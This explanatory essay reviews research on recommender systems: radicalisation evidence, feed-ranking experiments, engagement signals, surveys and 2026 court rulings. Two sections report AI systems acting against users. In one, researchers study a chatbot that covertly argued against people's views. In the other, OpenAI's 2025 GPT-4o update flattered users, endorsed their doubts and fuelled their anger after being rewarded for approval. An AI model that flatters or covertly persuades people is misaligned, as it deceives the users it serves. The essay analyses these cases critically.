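In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued in the New York Times that YouTube leads viewers to ever more extreme videos and may be one of the century's most powerful radicalising instruments. People often call this a rabbit hole, a term the European Commission also uses in its cases against TikTok and Meta. *Systematic review: YouTube recommendations and problematic content* (2022) found that six of seven studies implicated recommendations in pathways to extremist content. One of them found extremist videos within two clicks of videos made to counter extremism. This shows that viewers can reach extremist videos through recommendations, but not how many do.

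Browsing records are better evidence on that point. *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022) used data from 1,181 Americans who installed a browser extension that recorded the videos they watched and the recommendations shown beside them between July and December 2020. The researchers used expert lists to identify extremist channels, such as those of white supremacists, and "alternative" channels, which present discredited views as unfairly marginalised. They counted rabbit-hole events, adding one condition to the definition at a time.

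| Condition added | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| The person followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The recommendation led to a more extreme type of channel | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| The person did not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| The person did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

Most views of extremist channels came from people who already subscribed to at least one. Subscribers to the channel being watched accounted for 55% of views, and subscribers to any extremist channel accounted for 85%. Only 0.6% of participants were responsible for 80% of the time spent on extremist videos. People who had expressed more hostility towards women in a 2018 survey watched far more of these channels in 2020, so for many of them the attitude came before the viewing the study recorded.

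Links from outside YouTube, such as other social networks and search engines, led to about half of the views of alternative and extremist videos, but also to 41% to 42% of the views of other videos. Subscriptions set alternative and extremist videos apart from other videos more than outside links do.

But a subscription doesn't show how someone first found a channel. Some subscribers may have discovered these channels through recommendations before 2019, when YouTube changed its recommendations to reduce the spread of borderline content. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge that susceptible people may already have been radicalised, and they treat their count as a lower bound. They also found that when someone was watching an extremist video, 41% of the recommendations beside it were for other extremist videos.

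The evidence therefore counts against the claim that YouTube was routinely leading ordinary viewers to extremism in late 2020. It is consistent with recommendations helping to maintain a small, committed audience, and it can't show what happened before 2019.

### Slanted recommendations in an experiment

Liu and colleagues tested whether recommendations change viewers by building a copy of YouTube's interface and running four experiments with 8,883 people in total. In three of them, participants watched an opening video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more. After each video, the site offered four recommendations taken from YouTube's own. For one group, three of the four agreed with the video just watched, while for the other, two agreed and two disagreed. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average.

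The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. The share of liberal videos that conservatives chose was 12 percentage points lower than with balanced recommendations, about the difference that random choice would produce. Among liberals, the share rose by 6 points.

Most effects on political views were indistinguishable from zero. The exceptions were small shifts of 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among some moderates, on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), both in the same experiment. The fourth experiment tested the rabbit-hole idea by showing people a fixed series of videos that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level. The increase in extremity had no detectable effect.

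One comparison comes close to a direct test of whether tastes changed. The researchers randomly gave moderates a liberal or a conservative opening video. Among those who then received balanced recommendations, the opening video made no difference to how many liberal videos they chose. It made a large difference among those who received slanted recommendations, but there the two groups had different videos to choose from. People's choices seem to have depended on which videos were offered rather than on any new taste, although one video is very little exposure.

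### Turning the algorithm off and on

The 2020 experiment by Guess and colleagues, in which reverse-chronological feeds reduced the time people spent on Facebook and Instagram, also measured their political views during the American election campaign. Over three months, the new feeds changed the political content people saw but had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes. A related experiment showed Facebook users less content from like-minded sources, again without measurable effects on attitudes. Critics later pointed out that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the comparison feed was not entirely the normal ranked one.

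These experiments tested what happens when people who have used a ranked feed for years stop using it. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, also tested what happens when people switch from a chronological feed to a ranked one. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the ranked feed or the chronological one for about seven weeks and paid them to stay on it. Before the experiment, 76% used the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one.

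| Outcome, in standard deviations | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative views on policy and current news | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 | 0.00 |

X users who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one were 4.7 percentage points more likely to share Republican policy priorities than those who stayed on the chronological feed, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. The change appeared mainly among Republicans and independents. The ranking algorithm had increased the share of conservative posts from 14.6% to 17.1% and reduced the share of posts by news organisations from 26.7% to 11.3%.

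Gauthier and colleagues explain the asymmetry partly by the accounts people followed. Switching ranking on raised the share of people who followed conservative accounts from 8.0% to 11.7%. Posts from these accounts then appeared in the chronological feed too, which contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had never switched. People who switched ranking off kept following the same accounts, so they still saw much of what the algorithm had introduced them to.

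This is good evidence that ranking can have effects that outlast it, but no participant switched ranking on and later off again, so the experiment did not measure how long the change in views lasts. People who had chosen the chronological feed may also be easier to influence than everyone else. And someone who followed a new account may have discovered a source they would always have liked. X has changed its algorithm since 2023, so the direction of the effect may be different now.

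### Moving hostile posts up or down

Switching between feeds changes many things at once. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that changed only the position or number of certain political posts on X. A language model checked each post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between parties, and a post counted if it expressed at least four. During the 2024 election campaign, 1,256 people used a browser extension for ten days. After three days of normal use, the extension began moving these posts down the feed for some participants and adding more of them for others.

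Participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Seeing 91% fewer of the hostile posts raised the rating by 2.1 points, and seeing 23% more lowered it by 2.5. The researchers compare each shift to about three years of change in American society. Both estimates are uncertain, with ranges from almost nothing to more than four points. A small increase in hostile posts had as much effect as removing nearly all of them, which is odd but could be chance given such wide ranges.

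People in the study who saw fewer hostile posts reported about 5 points less anger in surveys inside the feed, but the effect on emotions was no longer significant in the final survey, the day after the experiment. Because the study ended there, it can't show whether the warmer feelings lasted any longer. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain also cautioned that the experiment took place in the most heated phase of the election, among people whose feeds were already full of politics.

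### A sleep campaign that increased late-night viewing

An experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms followed users for weeks after the intervention ended. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), Luo, Yao and Zhang analyse a campaign in which 28 celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers that it was late and they should go to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform raised the ranking scores of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of users. The boost ended for each user once one reminder had appeared in their feed.

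The researchers compared 100,000 users from each group. Late-night use was 14.75% higher in the group with the boost, and total use was 2.18% higher. Total use stayed about 1% higher for six more weeks. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week after the campaign.

Luo and colleagues argue that the campaign retrained the recommender. In their account, the system had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity content, so it rarely showed them any and collected little data that could correct the estimate. The reminders produced new data, and after the campaign the system recommended a larger share of games, anime and sport and a smaller share of books and farming. Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity content in people's feeds gained the most. On this reading, the system got better at matching tastes that users already had.

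The experiment shows convincingly that the campaign increased viewing, but it is less clear whether it changed the recommender or the users. The feed changed only slightly. Games, for example, rose from 3.9% of recommendations to about 4.1%, which seems too little to explain several weeks of extra late-night viewing. Luo and colleagues attribute much of the remaining increase to better recommendations within each category, since people also became more likely to watch what the system recommended, but this could equally mean that the users had changed.

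Habit could also explain the result, although the researchers reject it because habit should repeat old viewing patterns rather than reshape the feed. People who get used to staying up later may watch different things at night, and the recommender would learn from that too. The size of the effect is also surprising for a single boosted clip. Only 18% of the group received a reminder, so the researchers estimate that late-night use rose by 93% among people who saw one because of the boost.

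### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

A recommender trained on engagement would change people's views only as a side effect. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested deliberate persuasion in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a general-purpose chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot secretly argued against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of these had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

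Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a vote on a monthly payment of $1,500, these effects would shift support by about 1 and 21 percentage points. The 1-point shift is too small to distinguish from zero.

The main obstacle was that the chatbot had few opportunities to bring up basic income. It did so in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page. Even among people who received the covert arguments because of the experiment, the estimated effect was only 0.068, and those whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to raise the topic were no more persuaded. Participants also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

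The tenfold gap between the two methods probably overstates the difference in their lasting influence, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterwards. In a separate test with the same participants, an assigned conversation with a chatbot that praised social media moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, but the effect had fallen to 0.10 three weeks later.

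A feed can show users posts on subjects they haven't brought up. In 2023, about half the posts in X's ranked feed were political. This may be one reason switching on that feed had a larger effect than the covert chatbot, although the experiments measured different opinions in different people.

### Size, persistence and what short experiments miss

The average effects of feeds on political views range from undetectable to small. The 0.12 standard deviation shift on X would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Effects of this size could matter in a close election, but they are much too small to amount to mass radicalisation.

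As with leaving Facebook, a small average effect could hide a large change in a few people, and these experiments are much too small to rule that out. Suppose recommendations moved one user in a hundred by a full standard deviation and did not affect anyone else. On a service with two billion users, 20 million people would change, but the average effect would be only 0.01 standard deviations. By the usual rule of thumb, a study would need about 157,000 people in each group to detect that reliably. Adjusting for people's earlier answers could reduce the number to tens of thousands, but the largest of the YouTube experiments analysed only 2,715 people.

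The length and timing of these studies are equally serious limits. Someone might change a little each month for years, and a study that lasts 23 minutes or ten days would miss it. The weekly surveys in the chatbot experiment showed no sign that the effect was growing, but eight weeks is also short. Most participants in feed experiments had already used ranked feeds for years. If most of the change happens in the first few months, an experiment that switches ranking off comes too late to detect it, as the results from X suggest.

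Like the deactivation experiments, these experiments affected only a small group, so they can't show what happens when a ranking system also influences a person's friends, or when creators adapt to it.

Most of them also measured political opinions, which are not the same as tastes. Someone can come to want more political videos without changing their mind about any policy, and a recommender that maximises clicks has more to gain from the change in taste. The sleep campaign had enough users and a long enough follow-up to study changes in taste, but it recorded only what people watched in feeds that had already diverged. Giving both groups the same selection of videos for one day after the campaign would have helped show whether the recommender or the users had changed.

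## Signals that could replace or correct clicks

Platforms have looked for better targets than clicks since at least 2012. Wang and colleagues subtracted the appeal of the headline, which needs no new data, but most companies have added other signals instead. These include what people do after a click, what they say when asked for their opinion, and whether they come back.

### Watch time

YouTube used to choose its suggested videos to maximise views. A view counted even if the person gave up after a few seconds, so a misleading thumbnail worked as well as a good video. Uploaders nicknamed the "Reply Girls" exploited this by posting responses to popular videos with thumbnails showing low-cut tops. In March 2012 YouTube began suggesting videos based on how long people would watch them, and it later extended the change to search. Daily views fell about 20% in one day, according to Business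 Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015).

In its simplest form, a watch-time score multiplies the probability of a click by the minutes that a viewer is likely to stay:

$$\text{score} = P(\text{click}) \times E[\text{minutes watched} \mid \text{click}]$$

If videos are scored by average watch time per person shown them, a misleading video that 10% of people click on and watch for one minute scores 0.1 minutes, while an honest one that 6% click on and watch for five minutes scores 0.3. YouTube also counted the time people spent on the videos that followed, and reported "less clicking, more watching" across the site.

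The change seems to have worked for the company in the long run. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) cites YouTube's report that clicks fell at first but retention, meaning that people keep coming back to a service, rose over time. The paper came out of a one-day workshop with 18 participants from seven large platforms, three universities and an institute. It combines public evidence with what the participants had seen at work, which outsiders can't check.

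Watch time brought its own distortions. Someone who finishes a four-minute video adds four minutes, while someone who gives up halfway through a padded twelve-minute version adds six. YouTube's 2012 post mentions that some creators were already making their videos longer for this reason, while others were making them shorter so that more viewers would reach the end. YouTube warned that either tactic could backfire, because it was optimising for the length of the whole viewing session.

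YouTube said in its post that if people watch more, "it signals to us that they're happier", but Kleinberg and colleagues pointed out that people can also stay longer than they want to. Cristos Goodrow, the engineering director behind the change, told WNYC Studios that the new system was like a shop that asks customers how much they liked a camera after they buy it. But watch time records only how long people watched, not how much they liked the video. The Los Angeles Times (2019) reported that YouTube was working on a measure called "quality watch time" and had not yet settled how it would work.

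### Facebook's points for interaction

In January 2018 Facebook announced that it would favour "meaningful social interactions" over passive viewing. According to internal documents described by the Wall Street Journal in 2021, a like earned a post one point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare earned five, and a substantial comment earned 30. Posts likely to earn many points then ranked higher in feeds.

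Facebook had a sensible reason to score long comments above likes, since they take more effort. Participants in the workshop also thought that interactions that take more effort tend to be better signs that someone will keep using a service. But people also write long comments when they are angry, and on Facebook's scale four long, angry comments outscored 100 likes. The Journal reported that European political parties told Facebook they had shifted towards negative posts because of the change.

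Facebook measured some effects on users by keeping the old ranking for a comparison group. Cunningham and colleagues report that 0.5% more people gave the highest satisfaction rating under the new ranking. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general wellbeing. In 2021 Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to move political posts up the feed. The weights meant to identify meaningful conversation had apparently done the opposite for politics.

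### Inferring value from one trusted signal

Facebook's engineers had to decide by hand how much a comment was worth. Milli and colleagues instead assume the meaning of one action, which they call the anchor, and use it to estimate what the other actions show about value. They tested the method on Twitter's notifications about tweets, using the "See less often" button as the anchor and assuming that nobody presses it on a notification they value.

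To see how the method works, suppose that people press the button on 1% of the notifications they click on. Suppose also that when they click on a notification and don't value it, they press the button 3% of the time. All the presses come from notifications without value, so a third of the clicked notifications must have had none, and two-thirds had some. If people press the button on only 0.2% of the notifications they both click on and reply to, the same calculation gives

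$$P(\text{not valued} \mid \text{click, reply}) = \frac{P(\text{button} \mid \text{click, reply})}{P(\text{button} \mid \text{click, not valued})} = \frac{0.2\%}{3\%} \approx 7\%$$

So people valued about 93% of the notifications they replied to. The full method applies this idea to a dozen kinds of behaviour in a Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables depend directly on which others. Besides the meaning of the button, the method assumes that pressing the button always carries information about value, that no other action depends on whether the person pressed it, and that a press means the same thing whatever else the person did.

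| Action on a notification | Estimated probability that the user valued it |
|---|---|
| Turned notifications off | 0% |
| Clicked | 65.2% |
| Watched the video | 77.2% |
| Clicked a link in the tweet | 83.6% |
| Replied | 93.2% |
| Stayed on the tweet for over 12 seconds | 94.8% |

The estimates depend heavily on the structure of the network. An earlier version left out the link between clicking and pressing the button, and in that version a click lowered the estimated probability of value from 50% to 31.6%. People often have to open a notification before they can tell that they don't want more like it, so clicks and complaints tend to occur together. Adding the link corrected the estimate.

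To estimate how people treat notifications they don't value, the researchers compared notifications that Twitter had sent at random with ones its algorithm had chosen. They made the rough assumption that users valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones. The percentages depend on this assumption, so the order of the actions is more informative than the exact figures.

Even the order is doubtful for replies, because the calculation assumes that people who don't value a tweet are equally likely to press the button whether or not they reply. Someone who replies in anger may not press it, because they have already vented or want to continue the argument. The method would then count the angry reply as a sign of value. On X, the posts people replied to matched their own values much less well than the posts they liked.

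A different anchor wouldn't necessarily help. Milli and colleagues advise against using likes as the anchor, because people also like tweets to bookmark them or end a conversation. They suggest checking the estimates against surveys, but their paper doesn't report doing so.

### Predicting the answers to surveys

Companies that want a more direct measure can survey people about a few items and train a model to predict their answers about the rest. Five of the seven platforms at the 2024 workshop used such surveys. Meta's *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram* (2023) describes combining predictions of behaviour with predictions based on survey answers.

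Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how Facebook uses survey answers to rank short videos. The company asks randomly chosen viewers how well a video matches their interests, on a scale from 1 to 5. A small model learns to predict whether a viewer's rating will be good or bad. Its inputs include the main ranking model's predictions. Videos with high predicted interest get a modest boost in the ranking, and those with low predicted interest move down.

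Meta's earlier rules for identifying videos that matched a person's interests were right only 48.3% of the time, according to users' survey answers. The new model raised this to 63.2%. In a test on more than 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Meta gives no margins of error, and the gain in engagement is about ten times what other companies report from similar changes.

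The Chinese platform Kuaishou shows a one-tap questionnaire on only about 0.5% of video views, and fewer than 2% of the viewers who see it answer. At most one view in 10,000 therefore produces an answer. If engineers simply added these answers to the training data, they would have little effect among billions of clicks and viewing times.

*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* describes how Kuaishou deals with this. Its engineers add a small set of parameters that the main model can use but only questionnaire answers can change. They also add a separate predictor that learns to rank satisfying videos above disappointing ones. Another term in the training objective pushes the main model's ranking towards the order that users' answers imply. The company tested the system for seven days in two settings on its short-video platform.

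| Change against the existing system | Setting 1 | Setting 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.929% | +0.531% |
| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.652% | −1.129% |
| Watch time | +0.563% | +0.456% |
| Videos forwarded | +2.177% | +2.052% |
| Seven-day retention measure | +0.042% | +0.043% |

The gains are small but appeared in both settings. Satisfaction and watch time also rose together, although the two-system model suggests that they will often conflict. The old ranking may still have been making mistakes that helped neither, such as mispredicting people's interests. Selection may also contribute, since a company is unlikely to deploy or publish a change that pleases users but reduces watch time.

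The predictions are weak. One platform told the workshop that its predictions typically have a correlation of about 0.2 with real answers, so they explain only 4% of the variation in those answers. They are still useful when there are many items to choose from. If answers and predictions follow a bell curve, the videos in the top tenth of predictions are on average 0.35 standard deviations more satisfying than a typical one. But as with clicks, stronger selection also favours videos whose predicted scores are too high.

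Creators can exploit those errors. Random surveys are hard to game, but Meta's predictor takes expected likes and viewing time as inputs. A creator who learns to trigger the behaviour that usually accompanies good survey answers can raise the predicted score without making users any more satisfied.

### Who answers, and what they are asked

People who answer surveys may differ from those who don't. If half of all viewers are satisfied and they answer twice as often as dissatisfied viewers, the survey will show 67% satisfaction. Companies can give more weight to answers from groups that rarely respond, such as occasional users, but this doesn't correct the bias that remains if satisfied and dissatisfied people within each group respond at different rates.

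The timing of a survey question also affects who answers it. Kuaishou's question appears only partway through a video, so people who swipe away at once never see it. Meta's researchers avoided this problem in a later set of surveys by asking about random videos, including ones people had skipped.

Survey answers also depend on wording. Cunningham and colleagues report that people answer "Do you like this post?" differently from "Is this post good for the world?" Almost everyone chooses 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, and "worth your time" is such a low standard that it barely separates good videos from very good ones. YouTube responded by offering mostly positive options, up to "absolutely outstanding". Platforms have also tried different wordings until they found a question whose answers agreed with their existing measures of quality. Such a question can make demoting content easier to defend,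 but because it was chosen for that agreement, the agreement is poor evidence that users share the platform's view.

The choice of question also determines what the system optimises. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues compared three questions. Meta put each one to between 58,000 and 77,000 people in 18 countries. They tested whether each answer helped predict if the person would return the next day. A model that already had data about the person's behaviour was right 78% of the time.

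| Question added to the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 78.0% |
| Was this video worth your time? | 78.0% |
| To what extent does this video match your interests? | 78.2% |
| How likely are you to return to view more posts like this? | 83.0% |

Only the last question made a significant difference. Meta then used predicted answers to that question to help rank a video feed. Videos with a predicted probability above 0.76 got a fixed boost, and those below 0.38 lost points in proportion to how far below they were. Over 14 days, visits per user rose 0.03% and reports of bad content fell 1.36%.

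Bakhshi and colleagues present the question about returning as the better measure of value. It certainly predicts next-day visits better, but someone who opens an app compulsively could truthfully answer "very likely" every time. "Was this video worth your time?" is much closer to asking about user utility, but the answers did not improve the company's predictions of who would return. A company that cares mainly about return visits therefore has a reason to drop the question, though for anyone who cares about users, the result suggests that next-day return may be a poor test of whether a survey works.

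None of these questions can show whether the user already had a taste or the recommender created it. Penalties on preference shift are meant to solve this problem.

### Buttons and written requests

People can also tell a service what they want without waiting for a survey, by blocking an account, muting a topic or pressing "Not interested". But at most of the platforms in the workshop, only a few per cent of people used any control beyond following accounts. Prompts and more visible buttons increase participation, by as much as tenfold at one platform.

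Low use of a setting doesn't show that people are content with the default. According to an internal Meta document quoted in a Massachusetts lawsuit, 0.72% of people turned on a setting that hides the number of likes when it was off by default, while 35% kept it on when it was on by default. Neither figure measures how many people want to see the counts, because most of the difference comes from the default.

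People rarely complain about posts, but the complaints they make are informative. In 2022 Facebook trained a model to predict when someone would dismiss a post, and used it in ranking. The share of posts that people called worth their time rose by 3.3%, and the prevalence of what Facebook called "viral inflammatory content" fell by 8% to 10%.

People also abuse controls that affect other people's feeds. A 2019 study found that some Twitter users reported tweets to help themselves or a cause. Some platforms limit how much these signals count, or give less weight to reports from users whose past reports proved unreliable.

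Language models may make controls more flexible. *CTRL-Rec* (2025) proposes that people tell a recommender what they want in ordinary words. Someone could ask for fewer political arguments and more local news, which no fixed set of buttons covers well. Participants in the workshop liked the general idea but doubted that people who rarely press a button would write full sentences. A request is also a stated preference, so it may describe the feed someone thinks they should want.

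### Quality scores and patience

Most platforms also give items a quality score that doesn't depend on who is viewing them. Google pays people to rate search results against written guidelines, and YouTube predicts which videos a rater would call sensational. A platform can also look at who likes an item. Facebook found in 2020 that comments popular with people across the political divide tended to be much better than those popular with only one side.

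Ranking by quality scores usually lowers engagement at first. When YouTube demoted videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was 0.5% lower after three weeks. After three months it was higher than in the comparison group. Facebook ran the opposite experiment by removing several quality scores, including the one for clickbait, from some people's ranking. After a month these people were more active and viewed about 0.4% more posts. After two years they were less active than everyone else.

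As with Facebook's notifications, a two-week test would have given the wrong answer in both cases. Workshop participants generally believed that many quality scores increase retention, and these cases support that belief. But the examples are few and come from companies that chose to keep the scores, and losses that never reversed may have gone unreported.

### Judging a session by whether people return

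A platform could optimise for return visits, on the assumption that a good experience brings people back. Engagement-based ranking already does well on this measure. Several platforms in the workshop keep some users on a mostly chronological feed for years, and those users visit less often and spend less time there. Users in Twitter's long-running group saw about 38% fewer posts a day. Habit, fear of missing out or a better feed could each explain why people return more often to a feed ranked by engagement.

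Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, try to separate these causes by their timing. They build on the model with two decision-makers but allow both to bring a person back. An impulsive pull fades quickly after a session, while the memory of a useful one lasts. They describe visits with a Hawkes process, a model in which each event makes another more likely for a while, as an earthquake does with aftershocks. The expected rate of visits at time *t* is

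$$\lambda(t) = \mu + \sum_{t' < t} \left[\alpha_1 \beta_1 e^{-\beta_1 (t - t')} + \alpha_2 \beta_2 e^{-\beta_2 (t - t')}\right]$$

Here μ is the rate at which the person would visit anyway, and *t*′ is the time of each past session. Each session causes α₁ extra visits through impulse and α₂ through usefulness. The impulsive effect fades at rate β₁ and the useful one at the slower rate β₂.

The table uses the paper's values of β₁ = 4 and β₂ = 1, taking the unit of time as a day. It compares a moreish session (α₁ = 0.4, α₂ = 0.1) with a useful one (α₁ = 0.1, α₂ = 0.4).

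| Extra visits per day caused by | Moreish session | Useful session |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately afterwards | 1.70 | 0.80 |
| One day later | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Two days later | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Total extra visits | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Each session causes half an extra visit in total, so a platform that counts visits would rate them equally. The moreish session brings people back within hours, and the useful one over the following days. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a platform with enough data on visits and on what each session contained can work out which kinds of content a person finds moreish and which they find useful. It can then rank by usefulness alone.

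In simulations, ranking by estimated usefulness gave users the most utility possible. Ranking by both kinds of appeal together gave them almost half as much, even when the two conflicted only slightly. But the researchers generated all the data from their own model. One experiment used about a million sessions for a single simulated user, and a person who opened an app ten times a day would take about 280 years to produce that many. Pooling sessions from similar users would help, but it would mean treating those users as one person.

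The method also requires the useful effect to fade more slowly than the impulsive one. If they fade at the same speed, visits can't be used to tell the two effects apart. This is most likely to happen with long-term addiction, since a strong habit can bring someone back for months, but the model leaves such addiction out. The model also assumes that what people see in a session doesn't depend on when they visited before, whereas a real feed adapts after every visit.

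### Mixing safe and risky items

Omar Besbes, Yash Kanoria and Akshit Kumar suggest a way to raise utility without measuring it for each person. They study a service that shows two items at a time. Most users prefer popular items, while a minority get far more from niche ones, and the service doesn't know at first who is in that minority.

For example, suppose a popular item is worth 1 to everyone, and a niche item is worth 10 to one user in twenty and nothing to the rest. Users who like the niche item also like the popular one, but choose the niche item when they see it. People open something on 80% of visits if they like one of the two items, and on 82% if they like both.

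Everyone opens something on 82% of visits when shown two popular items, and no other pair does better. A system that maximises engagement therefore gains nothing by showing a niche item, and an average visit is worth 0.82. If the system shows one item of each kind on the first three visits, engagement on those visits is about two percentage points lower, but 99% of the fans open a niche item at least once. The system can then keep showing those fans a niche item and show everyone else two popular items, which returns engagement to 82% and raises the average value of a visit to almost 1.19.

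Experimenting with the niche item loses little engagement because the popular item is shown too. If the service had only one slot, showing the niche item to everyone would cut engagement from 80% to 4%. A formula that scores each post separately, like X's, doesn't account for the benefit of showing a mixture, so engineers would have to add the mixture deliberately.

The service still needs some idea of how much niche items are worth to the people who choose them. Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar first assume the service knows this for users as a group, then relax the assumption. The approach also relies on people choosing the item they value more when they see both. People would choose a clickbait item as readily as a good one, so mixing helps with hidden tastes but not with misleading headlines.

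### When a thumbs-up misled OpenAI

OpenAI's experience with ChatGPT shows that thumbs-up ratings can mislead, even though pressing the button is a deliberate judgement and so seems to be better evidence than a click. On 24 and 25 April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind the chatbot. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

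OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Because several changes seem to have contributed, the episode doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. But Williams and colleagues had already found in simulations that a chatbot trained on approval learns to tell users what they want to hear.

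OpenAI's tests missed the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update because users had responded well. The company said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The A/B test had the same weakness as the training, because both relied on what people liked at the time.

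A complaint may be better evidence that an item is bad than approval is that it is good. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, whereas a thumbs-up can reward agreement. Twitter's "See less often" button and Facebook's dismissals seem to fit this pattern. However, a system trained only to avoid complaints could still flatter people, because few people complain about being flattered.

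OpenAI changed the model and said it would also change its release procedures. It would test for flattery before each release and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds to block the release. It also planned to let volunteers try some versions early and to give more weight to testers who spend time talking to the model. It committed to blocking a release over these testers' concerns even when the A/B test results are good.

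## What courts and regulators have required

Most earlier regulation of online harm dealt with content, such as which posts a platform must remove and how quickly. In 2026, courts and regulators paid much more attention to how companies design their services. Some of their measures change the metric that engineers train the ranking to raise. Others change parts of the interface, such as autoplay or notifications. Others limit exposure, meaning how much people see and how often they see the same kind of thing.

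| Measure | What it changes | Who it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's settlement with US states | Metric, interface and exposure | Under-18s | Agreed in August |
| California's law on feeds | Metric and interface | Under-16s | Signed in September |
| EU findings on TikTok's "addictive design" | Mainly interface | TikTok users in the EU | Preliminary |
| EU findings on TikTok's "rabbit holes" | Metric and exposure | TikTok users in the EU | Preliminary |
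| EU KIDS Act | Metric, interface and exposure | Under-18s | Proposal |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | Interface | All consumers | Proposal |
| Australia's prompts to switch ranking off | Metric | Users in Australia | Consultation |

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Personalization and Youth Online* (2026) concludes that no single measure covers all the risks of personalisation and that each has trade-offs.

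### Two verdicts in March 2026

On 24 March a jury in Santa Fe found that Meta had broken New Mexico's consumer protection law, and set penalties of $375 million. The state's attorney general had accused the company of misleading the public about how safe its apps were and of exposing children to sexual exploitation. Much of the case therefore had little to do with ranking. According to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026), a judge said in a later ruling that Meta had contributed to a youth mental health crisis, and ordered it to pay $567 million and change its apps. Meta said it would appeal.

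The Los Angeles verdict came a day after the one in Santa Fe and was more directly about design. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M., started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. She said that features such as infinite scroll and autoplay had addicted her and damaged her mental health. The jury found that Meta and YouTube were negligent in designing their services and had failed to warn users of the danger. It awarded $3 million in compensation, 70% of it from Meta, and another $3 million in punitive damages. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, said they would appeal.

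Six million dollars is very little for these companies, but the case was a test for more than a thousand similar ones. The verdict is limited evidence about social media. The jury had to decide whether negligence was more likely than not a substantial cause of one person's harm, while the deactivation experiments estimated small average effects. The verdict and the experiments can both be right if serious harm falls on a minority. The verdict also doesn't separate the effect of engagement-based ranking from the effects of the other features.

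### Design or speech

The plaintiffs focused on design because American law makes it hard to sue over content. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 stops courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post. The First Amendment also protects a company's choices about which speech to carry. The judge in Los Angeles therefore told jurors not to consider the content of the posts and videos K.G.M. had seen.

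Mike Masnick, the founder of Techdirt, objects that design can't be separated from content in this way. He argues that nobody would get hooked on a feed of videos of paint drying, even with the same infinite scroll and autoplay. On this view, lawsuits about design are really about speech, and companies that fear them will restrict lawful posts.

In the autoplay experiment on Netflix, both groups had the same catalogue, but people without autoplay watched less. An interface feature can therefore increase viewing time without changing the content on offer, though only if people want to watch that content. Ranking is harder to separate from content, because a recommender affects people by choosing what they see. Someone who says that a feed of sad videos harmed them is objecting to the videos as well as the ranking formula.

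In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court majority treated a feed that applies a company's content standards as the company's own expression, but said it was not ruling on feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. Engagement-based ranking comes close to that description. In the same year, a federal appeals court held in *Anderson v. TikTok* that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own speech, so Section 230 did not protect them. Platforms that describe ranking as their own expression therefore help their case under the First Amendment but can weaken it under Section 230.

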